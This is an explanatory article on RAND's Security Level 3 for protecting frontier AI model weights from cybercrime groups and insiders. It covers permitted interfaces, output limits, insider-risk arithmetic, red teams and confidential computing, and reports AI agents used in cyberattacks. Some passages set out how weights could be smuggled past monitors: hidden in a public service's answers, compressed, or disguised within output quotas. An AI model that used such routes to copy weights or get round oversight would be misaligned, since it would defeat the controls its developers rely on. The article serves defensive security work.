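# RAND Security Level 3: protecting frontier AI model weights from cybercrime groups and insiders

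## What is SL3, and which attackers is it meant to stop?

Security Level 3 (SL3) is the third of five levels that RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, proposed in May 2024 for companies developing frontier AI models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The levels cover only the protection of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, who steals the weights or helps someone else steal them.

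RAND also published a brief, Nevo's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, which outlines the attack methods and the five levels. The longer report gives the definitions, the scores behind them and the full lists of measures.

### Why the weights matter

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids almost all of the expense. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins. But the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

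A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when someone runs a stolen copy on their own machines.

Weights are also more practical to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read them in full, so a company can restrict copying without stopping their work.

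When RAND published its report, it counted one clear leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, and described the loss as irreversible. Once weights are public, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. RAND cited press coverage of Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND did not say who released either copy or whether that person had authorized access, so the two cases, as RAND presents them, do not show which kind of attacker a company should fear.

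### How RAND built the levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: six information security specialists from national security agencies, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations, and two specialists in insider threats. The company staff, close to half the interviewees, knew the systems best, but their employers would have to pay for the measures, so they also had a stake in how demanding the levels were.

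With the experts' help, the team sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Each security level is meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number.

| Attacker category | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
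| OC2, professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals (outsiders) | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

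Each category includes the abilities of those below it. The names are only examples, and where a name conflicts with the stated resources, the resources define the category.

Next the team listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. Some groups are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen passwords. Others cover attacks on suppliers, physical break-ins, attacks specific to AI systems, and "human intelligence", which includes bribery and extortion. The team included a method if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if most experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public.

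The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are rounded judgments that the team adjusted over several rounds and in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

These scores estimate an attack's chance of success against an average technology company with only commonplace protections, roughly those of SL1. For methods that exist to defeat a particular defense, the team assumed the company had that defense. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker directly closer to the weights, even when other steps remain. Bribery's score of 4 for OC3 therefore means that a syndicate has an estimated 60 to 80 percent chance of using bribery to get directly closer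 to such a company's weights, not of stealing them.

A countermeasure belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at SL3, the first level to include a formal insider threat program. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so measures against it start at SL4. A military takeover of the site scores above 1 only for OC5.

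Reading down the whole table gives a good idea of what separates SL3 from SL2. Fourteen of the 38 methods are at 1 for OC2 and above 1 for OC3. Bribery and extortion make the largest jump, from 1 to 4. Direct physical access to sensitive systems goes from 1 to 3. Access to large numbers of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor and the security community do not yet know about, goes from 1 to 2. Nine methods remain at 1 even for OC3, among them armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. (Nevo and colleagues give the number as eight in their text, but their table has nine.)

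The cutoff is lenient in that a score of 1 still allows an attacker up to a one-in-five chance of success per operation, and Nevo and colleagues note that the overall risk grows with repeated attempts. If each of ten independent operations had a 10 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time.

The team also used judgment in applying the rule. They settled the final lists through repeated consultation, considering how measures interact and the need for backup when one fails. For example, eavesdropping scores 2 for OC3, but shielding the weight storage setup against it first appears at SL4.

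### The attackers in OC3

For outsiders, OC3 means an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to $1 million on one target. They have major attack infrastructure but start without any access to the company. Nevo and colleagues put many world-renowned criminal hacker groups in this category, along with well-resourced terrorist organizations and industrial spies.

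The same category includes insiders. A disgruntled employee has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but may already have extensive access to what the syndicate is looking for. RAND gives the example of a senior member of the research team.

RAND groups cybercrime groups and insiders together in SL3 because a robust defense against either takes a comparable level of investment. The defenses overlap only in part, so the SL3 list includes the measures for both. A company worried only about criminal gangs will find measures on the list that it might not have chosen.

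A company worried only about outsiders arguably still needs many of the defenses against insiders. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop or account is hard for the company's systems to distinguish from that employee, so limiting what a single employee can do also limits the outsider. Nevo and colleagues accordingly advise companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, whether because they are insiders, have zero-days or have studied the system longer than its developers did.

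For each method, the OC3 score describes whichever member of the category is best at it. The column as a whole therefore describes an attacker with both a top criminal group's technical skill and a well-placed employee's access, a combination few real attackers would have. As a result, the scores somewhat overstate the threat from any one attacker, though perhaps not from a syndicate that has bribed an employee.

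SL3 covers insiders, whom SL2 leaves out of its threat model even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. SL3 does not claim to withstand operations by leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies, which SL4 addresses. The top cyber-capable nations can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

### What the SL3 benchmark is

RAND defines each security level by which attackers a system can likely defeat. It also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to reach that level. The SL3 benchmark includes everything in SL1 and SL2 and adds controls on storage, access, monitoring, staff and testing.

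A company could adopt every measure on the list and still lack the intended protection because it implemented some of them badly, or it could reach the same protection with different measures. Nevo and colleagues describe the benchmarks as neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and intend them to inform a security team's decisions without replacing its judgment. RAND kept this approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models and calls it "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

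The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted the bar slightly higher, some slightly lower, and others would have added or dropped a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. One view held that the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker, and another that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also agreed more about what attackers can do in OC1 to OC3 than in the state categories, so SL3 is one of the better-supported parts of the framework. It is still a summary of expert opinion and was not derived from tests of companies that had adopted the list.

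### Criminals with AI agents in 2026

The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND warned that the scores for social engineering (tricking people into granting access), password cracking and all the AI-specific attacks were likely to go out of date quickly.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Its statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns tools that let AI agents carry out attacks. Developers built these tools for red-teaming, the practice of hiring skilled attackers to test a system's defenses. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing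 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC found that the agents were faster than human attackers, searched more exhaustively and were cheap to run at scale. It did not find them inventive, since none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions may be stealthier. It concluded that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

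For a company deciding about SL3, this is only partly reassuring. The NCSC was describing attacks across many sectors, and its examples of what agents find, a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, are lapses that the SL1 and SL2 measures already target. We can't tell from its verdict whether good practice would stop a syndicate that spends months attacking one AI company. Faster hacking tools are also little guide to the risk from an employee who already has access.

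A test published a week later is more relevant to skilled attackers. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and though the designers had planted no route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, RAND's $1 million budget for OC3 would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, and its $10,000 budget for OC2 would pay for almost 60.

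However, the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. The testers had also disabled one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC still thinks cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, and RAND's scores are from before 2025.

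RAND defines OC3 by people, time and money, so if attacks came to need fewer resources, the definition would stay the same but an OC3 group could do more. Most of the digital methods already scored above 1 for OC3 in 2024, so under RAND's rule their countermeasures are in SL3 whether the true figure today is 2 or 5. A higher score would mean that those countermeasures have to work better.

The list's contents are more likely to shift one level down. If a lone professional with $10,000 can now do some of what required a syndicate in 2024, then measures that RAND reserved for SL3 belong in SL2, and a company that stopped at SL2 has less protection than that level is meant to provide. How soon this happens depends largely on when attackers can get such models without safeguards. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

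## How does SL3 keep the weights from being copied?

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations. There can be separate copies for training, research and the public service, but employees cannot make more at will. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to another server on the company's internal network when they need to, as long as each copy has the required protections.

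Machines that store the weights or their encryption keys cannot also run less secure software. They cannot serve other organizations either, which rules out the shared machines cloud providers commonly rent out. Anyone walking from a public area to those machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. No third-party service has access to the weights.

A company sometimes needs another full copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data center. Several people must approve each one, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the company records the copying. The new copies stay under the same access controls.

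### The three permitted interfaces

Central storage does little to stop an employee who can open the weights file and copy it. RAND therefore rules out direct read access to any copy. Even authorized users must work through approved interfaces that make copying hard. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, RAND's lead author compared this with public access to a commercial model, whose weights anyone can use, but only by sending the model questions. Nevo wants companies to restrict their own staff in a similar way, but with more interfaces because researchers need to do more.

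RAND suggests three interfaces, called A, B and C. A security team can reject any of them as too weak or approve others, but every route to every copy of the weights has to meet at least one approved set of constraints.

Interface A consists of functions that the security team has vetted. When a user calls a function, the server runs it on the weights and returns only the result. The public service takes text and returns the model's answer. For researchers who want to train the model further, RAND suggests a pair of functions. One takes an input in numerical form, runs it through the model and returns the output of the final layer. The other takes gradients for the final layer, which show how its output should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the input. Only trusted researchers can call this pair, and neither function returns the weights.

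The vetting has to account for repeated calls to a function. RAND's first example is a function that returns a single weight, chosen by its position. One call reveals almost nothing, but a program can request every position in turn. At a million calls a second, it would read a trillion weights in about 12 days. RAND's second example is code that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model during training) and returns the score. Whoever writes the formula can make the score carry information about the weights.

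Interface B lets researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much data can leave it. In RAND's example, the server has two connections. Researchers upload code and data through one, which carries nothing out. Results leave through the other at no more than 400 KB per hour. Nevo stressed that the limit has to count every kind of output, because a thief could run a calculation that disguises stolen weights as something else.

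Interface C is an isolated network with no outside connection. Engineers can run any code and produce unlimited output, but the computers' USB ports and Bluetooth are off, and guards or other security measures keep electronic devices from entering or leaving the room. This relies on people being unable to carry much data out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more than the other interfaces and is harder to scale. It may also become harder to ensure nobody is carrying a digital device.

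### Caps on people and approvals

RAND caps how many people can use the more flexible routes: 100 for the output-limited server, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for the ability to make copies. Each person needs a concrete reason for access, and permissions lapse unless the company renews them.

Someone who could rewrite an interface's code could remove the output limit or add a function that returns the weights. RAND's defense is multiparty authorization, which requires at least two people to approve any sensitive action, including every update to security-relevant code. The company also has to close ways around this rule, such as a "force submit" option or direct access to the files. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause significant delays.

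The company also monitors how people use their access. Staff check samples of what goes in and out, and automated systems look for jumps in volume and other unusual traffic. Most of this still depends on software. Hardware-enforced output limits and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, start only at SL4.

### How many people can a company trust?

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that any given one would not leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The same calculation gives very different results for RAND's other two caps.

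| People with full read access | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 33% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees, given the value of the weights and the risk of bribery or extortion. According to Nevo, hundreds of people had access in 2024, even at the companies that took security most seriously. If 300 people each independently had a 98 percent chance of not leaking the weights, the chance of no leak would be about 0.2 percent.

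The 98 percent figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 99.9 percent for each person, a group of 50 would have a 95 percent chance of no leak. The example also sets no time period, although a person who is trustworthy this year may be in debt or angry with the company in five years.

The table also simplifies by treating each employee's decision to leak as independent. A bitter dispute with management could push many employees toward leaking at once, and a criminal group could approach several of them. If each person's chance of leaking stayed the same, these shared causes would make the chance of no leak at all higher than the table shows. But any leak would be more likely to involve several people, and a two-person rule is weakest against people who cooperate.

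The calculation assumes that each person can steal the weights alone, which the restricted interfaces are meant to prevent. A dishonest researcher on the output-limited server can copy only a small amount each month, and one on the isolated network would have to smuggle a storage device past security. RAND can therefore allow 100 people to use the output-limited server without accepting an 87 percent chance of a leak.

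The main protection against theft by the 20 people who can make copies is that they need other people's approval. Suppose a theft required two willing people among those 20, and each has the same 98 percent chance of being unwilling. The chance that the group contains at least two willing people is about 6 percent, compared with 33 percent for at least one. A real company would do somewhat better or worse, depending on who the approvers are and how carefully they check.

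### How long would a theft take under an output limit?

Output limits are practical because the weights are so large. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could get a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal 1 TB of weights would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty researchers working together would need 20 months, by which time the model might be out of date.

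However, a thief may not need the whole terabyte. If a company stores each weight as a 16-bit number, rounding it to 4 bits cuts the size to a quarter, and models with 4-bit weights still perform decently. Many frontier models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given answer. RAND thinks stealing part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, the two reductions would leave a sixteenth of the original size.

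RAND expects attackers to find more ways to reduce the amount of data they need to steal. It advises companies to assume that attackers need at most a tenth of the weights' full size, and preferably to assume even less. If attackers need only 100 GB, copying it would take one researcher about 8 years, or 50 researchers working together about 2 months.

Later research suggests that a tenth is not cautious enough. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small open model about 16-fold. After some retraining, its score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model several times larger fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent when compressed only about sevenfold, though it also received much less retraining. Brown and colleagues think 100-fold compression may be possible for large models, but they did not run full performance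 tests on the large models behind that estimate.

The table below applies these discounts to a model with 1 TB of weights. The last column uses a different RAND figure, a limit on the server's total yearly output of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights, or less than 10 GB for this model.

| Amount worth stealing | One researcher, 1 GB a month | 50 researchers, 50 GB a month | Whole server, 10 GB a year |
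|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (all of it) | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| 100 GB (a tenth) | 8 years | 2 months | 10 years |
| 62.5 GB (16-fold compression) | 5 years | 5 weeks | 6 years |
| 10 GB (100-fold compression) | 10 months | 6 days | 1 year |

The quotas are far looser than the 1 percent limit. One researcher's 12 GB a year exceeds the limit for a 1 TB model, and 50 researchers could take out 600 GB, or 60 percent of the weights. The quotas would fit within the limit only if the model were larger than 60 TB. RAND's example of 400 KB per hour allows about 3.5 GB a year for the whole server, well within 1 percent of 1 TB. RAND also advises companies to base their limits on the discounted size. If that is 100 GB, a 1 percent limit would allow all users combined 1 GB a year.

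These times also assume a steady rate of output. If a company set a monthly quota but no limit on speed, 50 researchers could take 50 GB in a single day, before anyone reacted. An hourly limit would prevent this.

Researchers may need far less than 1 GB a month. Nevo reasoned that people can take in at most about 100 bits per second. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours every working day would use about 8 MB a month, and 100 such people would use just under 10 GB a year, which fits RAND's 1 percent.

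Limiting output only works if the software wastes very little of it. Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants to see a chart. Sending the image uses a lot of output, so the server would send only the underlying numbers and the researcher's computer would draw the chart. RAND says companies may need to develop such tools, partly so people don't use up their quota by accident.

### Limits on a public service

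At SL3, the limit on total output applies to researchers who run their own code but not to the public service, which can use interface A. This may leave a gap, because an attacker who takes over the servers behind the public service could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every connection.

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* for limiting the output of those servers too. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that this could cheaply prevent anyone from stealing the weights without getting past the data center's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense.

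A limit on outgoing data is less effective for a popular service because the service has to send so much text. The 2026 post *text compression can be used to help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. If the limit were just high enough for normal traffic, an attacker who controlled all the output could take the weights in about a day. But a commenter on the post pointed out that customers would get no answers during that day, and someone would notice. To stay hidden, a thief would have to use only a fraction of the traffic, which would make the theft slower.

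A company can gain more time by compressing the model's answers before they leave the protected servers and setting a tighter limit on outgoing data, because text compresses much better than weights do. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any of the text. With a limit tightened to match, copying the weights would take roughly ten days instead of one.

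A company can also rerun requests on a trusted server to check whether the model would have produced the answers that went out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and found that, for one open model, it left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of one, and they present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, acknowledge that no such check can close the channel completely, because the server has to answer its customers.

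### Costs and disagreements

The three permitted interfaces would disrupt a lot of ordinary research. RAND notes that many existing workflows fit none of them because they give the user full access to the weights. Examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally. A company would have to adapt those tools or move the work to the isolated network, which only 50 people may use. Some employees complained to RAND's interviewers about being restricted to predefined code. Nevo said that people disagree about whether interpretability research requires reading large parts of the weights.

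The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's caps are a compromise. Only the cap on how many people can make copies is that low, and better interfaces are supposed to make the larger numbers safe. The insider example supports the stricter experts if access means being able to read the whole file. It is much weaker evidence about people who can only use a well-built interface.

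Output limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate". Some experts considered them extremely useful and thought a company could introduce them without seriously restricting legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The two sides may have had different systems in mind. A few gigabytes a year could be enough for researchers who mainly read results, but a public service that sends out a terabyte of text a day cannot operate under such a limit. The later compression research also strengthens the skeptics' argument, since a limit that looks strict for 1 TB is much weaker if 10 GB is worth stealing.

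Bandwidth limits have nonetheless gained support. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes physical bandwidth limits around the systems that hold the weights, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth. Neither example shows how much the limits would slow down legitimate work, such as research. The studies of compression and answer-checking did not test this either, since they measured only how fast a thief could work.

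## Which measures did RAND put first, and how far were AI companies from SL3 in 2024?

RAND's five benchmarks contain 167 recommended measures in all, by Nevo's count in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. In its summary, RAND picks out eight urgent priorities for companies developing frontier models:

- Write a security plan, based on a comprehensive threat model, for preventing theft of the weights and unauthorized access to them.
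- Centralize all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems with access controls.
- Reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights.
- Harden the interfaces to the model so that they are difficult to use for copying the weights.
- Set up insider threat programs.
- Invest in defense-in-depth, meaning several layers of protection in case some fail.
- Hire skilled outside red teams that realistically simulate the relevant attackers.
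- Use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running.

The plan identifies who the company needs to stop. The next three priorities are the central storage, caps on access and permitted interfaces described above. The other four need more explanation.

### Insider threat programs

At SL3, a company runs background checks on all employees. Anyone with access to the weights or another sensitive system also goes through extensive screening every six months, which can reveal debts or outside pressure that arose after they were hired.

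Employees learn how to recognize suspicious behavior and outsiders' attempts to recruit them, and where to report concerns. RAND suggests the security team also stage attacks to see whether employees report them.

The case for this training rests partly on a 2019 US Defense Department study of cases from 1985 to 2017. According to RAND, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed concerning behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. Some thefts might therefore be preventable if people reported such behavior sooner. But the figure covers only convicted thieves, and it doesn't show how many honest employees behaved the same way. It also implies that most of the cases had no such warning on record, so a company can't rely on reports alone.

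The program is also meant to deter theft. The company tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights and will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence. RAND notes that having employees sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance. A company would need to apply the threat carefully, because people who fear prosecution for a careless mistake may hide it, and at SL2 RAND wants employees to be able to report a lost device without blame.

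SL3 requires much less vetting than governments use for their most sensitive jobs. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights enter a program comparable to the one the US uses for nuclear weapons personnel, with some monitoring of the employees themselves.

### Two independent security layers

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires defense-in-depth, specifically two independent security layers. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if attackers had defeated all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if either one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed, because a real attacker might have a zero-day that defeats the other layer.

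Nevo explained the benefit with probabilities. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through each of two layers, the chance of getting through both is 1 percent. But if both layers depend on the same administrator accounts, one stolen password could defeat them together, and the chance is closer to 10 percent.

Nevo illustrated the need for layered defenses with the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attributed to a Russian espionage group. The attackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' software. About 18,000 organizations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. They had access for an estimated 14 months before they were detected. The victims' outer defenses did little because the malicious code arrived through a channel they trusted, and Nevo thought more defense-in-depth would have been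 very useful. SL3 isn't meant to stop state operations like this one, but an employee, or a criminal group with a zero-day, could also start behind the first line of defense.

Two layers protect only the routes they cover, so if another server holds a less secure copy of the weights, a thief can steal that copy without facing either layer. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

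### Outside red teams

SL2 requires an accredited outside organization to review the system and try to break in. At SL3, the outside team must be able to simulate an OC3 attacker. RAND expects such teams will often include people from groups like Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software.

The company gives this team substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and employee credentials so that it can test what an insider could do. The testers can generally request any other access they need to test another part of the system. They pay special attention to the interface to the weights and to how it checks users' identities.

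This help makes up for the testers' limited time. A syndicate could spend months working out how the system is built, or bribe an employee for a password. Testers who start with the code and a password can skip those steps. Nevo suggested also giving them a few "cards", each of which lets them pass one defense as if they had a zero-day for it. The help stands in for abilities the company expects real attackers to have, so if the testers reach the weights, the company can't object that a real attacker would have had no such help.

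Nevo also said a useful test requires that the security team not receive reports of what the testers are doing, since the test is partly meant to check whether the team notices them. The testers' pay should also depend partly on whether they succeed. Nevo had heard organizations say that they always detect their red teams, even though the teams always get in. If the testers had no incentive to stay hidden, detecting them is little evidence that the organization would detect a thief.

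RAND put red-teaming on its urgent list because there is no good way to prove from first principles that a system is secure, and a single bad line of code can undermine the whole system. For the same reason, a red team's failure to break in shows only that this team did not find a way in during the time it had.

### Confidential computing

A company can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, but on ordinary hardware it has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls the machine can then copy them.

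With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Only this area holds the decryption key, and it runs only code that the company has audited and signed. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases nothing but the model's response.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. But RAND described it as "not production-ready" in mid-2024 and placed it in the SL4 benchmark, with the note "when available", so a company can meet the SL3 benchmark without it. The priority list covers what companies should start working on, not the minimum for any one level.

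RAND's conditions for using confidential computing include protection against physical attacks, which no AI chip with that feature offered in 2024. Nevo told Rodriguez in an interview that Nvidia's H100 was the only AI chip with confidential computing and that its threat model excluded physical attacks. Confidential computing also does not stop someone from imitating a model by collecting its answers, or from tampering with the hardware before delivery. The company still has to trust the people who decide which code to sign.

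Confidential computing still needed work in 2025. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommended that the US government fund research on it and other hardware defenses to close the gap between the laboratory and commercial use.

### Monitoring, patching and staffing

The SL3 benchmark also includes many less prominent requirements. Besides jumps in traffic, automated monitoring checks for unusually long connections and more output than a human could read. It adds up activity across all of a user's sessions, so that a thief can't avoid notice by splitting the work into small pieces. The company also keeps a protected reference copy of its security software and frequently compares the running versions with it.

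RAND also includes decoys, known as honeypots. For example, the company could put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has any reason to use. If anyone opens the file, the security team gets an alert. Most employees don't know which decoys exist. RAND acknowledges that the measure is controversial and that many experts think it is ineffective.

Some requirements come with numbers, which show how much more demanding SL3 is than SL2:

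| Requirement | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates on personal devices | Within 7 days | Within 2 days, if critical | Same as SL3 |
| Security updates on production systems | Within 21 days | Within 7 days, if critical | Same as SL3 |
| Size of security team | Qualified people on call at all times | At least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more |
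| Team members with experience of state-level attackers | None required | At least 1 | At least 10 |
| Independent security layers | None required | 2 | 4 |

RAND gives the update deadlines as examples. A device that misses its deadline loses access. The 5 percent rule applies to companies with more than 480 employees, so a company of 2,000 would need a security team of 100.

The deadlines may now be too long. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on frontier companies' security, reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and the confirmation of an exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An attacker working at that speed could use an exploit well before a two-day deadline expires, and a production system might stay exposed for most of a week. This makes the second independent layer more important, because the first will sometimes have a known, unpatched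 flaw.

SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, or equivalent measures. RAND uses the standard as a reference for how strong the protections should be and does not require any certification.

### What RAND estimated in 2024

RAND wrote in its May 2024 report that frontier AI companies had not yet comprehensively implemented the eight priorities, and that most of the eight were "feasible to achieve within about a year given prioritization". The most likely exception is confidential computing, which the report's summary describes as more challenging than the rest. RAND's press release was worded less carefully and described all eight as feasible in that time. Rodriguez spoke of seven priorities that were feasible within about a year when she interviewed Nevo that summer.

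A company could complete the eight priorities and still lack the staff, update schedule or physical security that SL3 requires, as well as anything it had missed from SL1 and SL2, so RAND was not estimating that companies were a year away from SL3. RAND gives five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and deploy the defenses needed against the most capable state attackers. The report gives no separate date for SL3 and does not rate individual companies.

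In the interview, Nevo would not discuss specific companies but said that AI companies in general had not fully centralized their copies of the weights, although they were working on it. Even at the most security-minded companies, hundreds of people had access, more than RAND's SL3 caps allow. If Nevo was right, even the leading companies fell short of the SL3 benchmark in mid-2024 on some of its most important measures.

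### Other estimates from 2024 and 2025

Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave a talk in 2024 called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. A summary of the talk puts most AI companies at level 2 to 3 on RAND's scale. This industry-wide range is too broad to show whether any company had reached SL3.

Dean (2025) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024 and said that Google "might be" at level 3. Dean expected the leading US companies to stay at level 2 until 2026 and then reach level 3, mainly by restricting high-bandwidth connections out of their data centers. These estimates come from *Security Forecast*, which supports AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years.

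Dean based the rating of OpenAI and Anthropic largely on the assumption that about 1,000 of their employees worked with the weights in their daily research. Dean also assumed that their security probably relied on Nvidia's confidential computing, which RAND had judged unready earlier that year. Anonymous polls at AI security workshops informed several of the forecasts, but the polls Dean shows about weight security cover theft by states and the difficulty of SL5, not whether any company had reached SL3.

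Dean also changed the definition of level 3, requiring a company to have a 95 percent chance of defeating an OC3 attempt to steal the weights in under two months. RAND says only that an SL3 system can "likely" stop such attackers, and it gives an OC3 operation several months. A company with an 80 percent chance of stopping an attack could therefore meet RAND's definition but fail Dean's. The reverse could happen if a company's defenses would hold for two months but not for six.

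Thiergart (2025) gave a slightly higher estimate in *Security* in May 2025. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry working on defenses against top-priority state attacks. Thiergart thought most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were "at a much lower security point". Thiergart presented this as a personal estimate and noted that the information was not public.

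In the same talk, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which is a reason to doubt the upper end of that estimate for some companies. RAND's SL2 allows weights to be stored only on servers, so a company that still let researchers do this in 2025 had not fully met SL2, however advanced its other defenses were.

Thiergart also mentioned an engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which has a reputation as a leader in security. This shows that Google was vulnerable to an insider, but it is weak evidence against Dean's tentative rating of level 3 for its weights. Documents are far smaller than a frontier model, so output limits that would stop someone from copying the weights might not stop them from taking documents.

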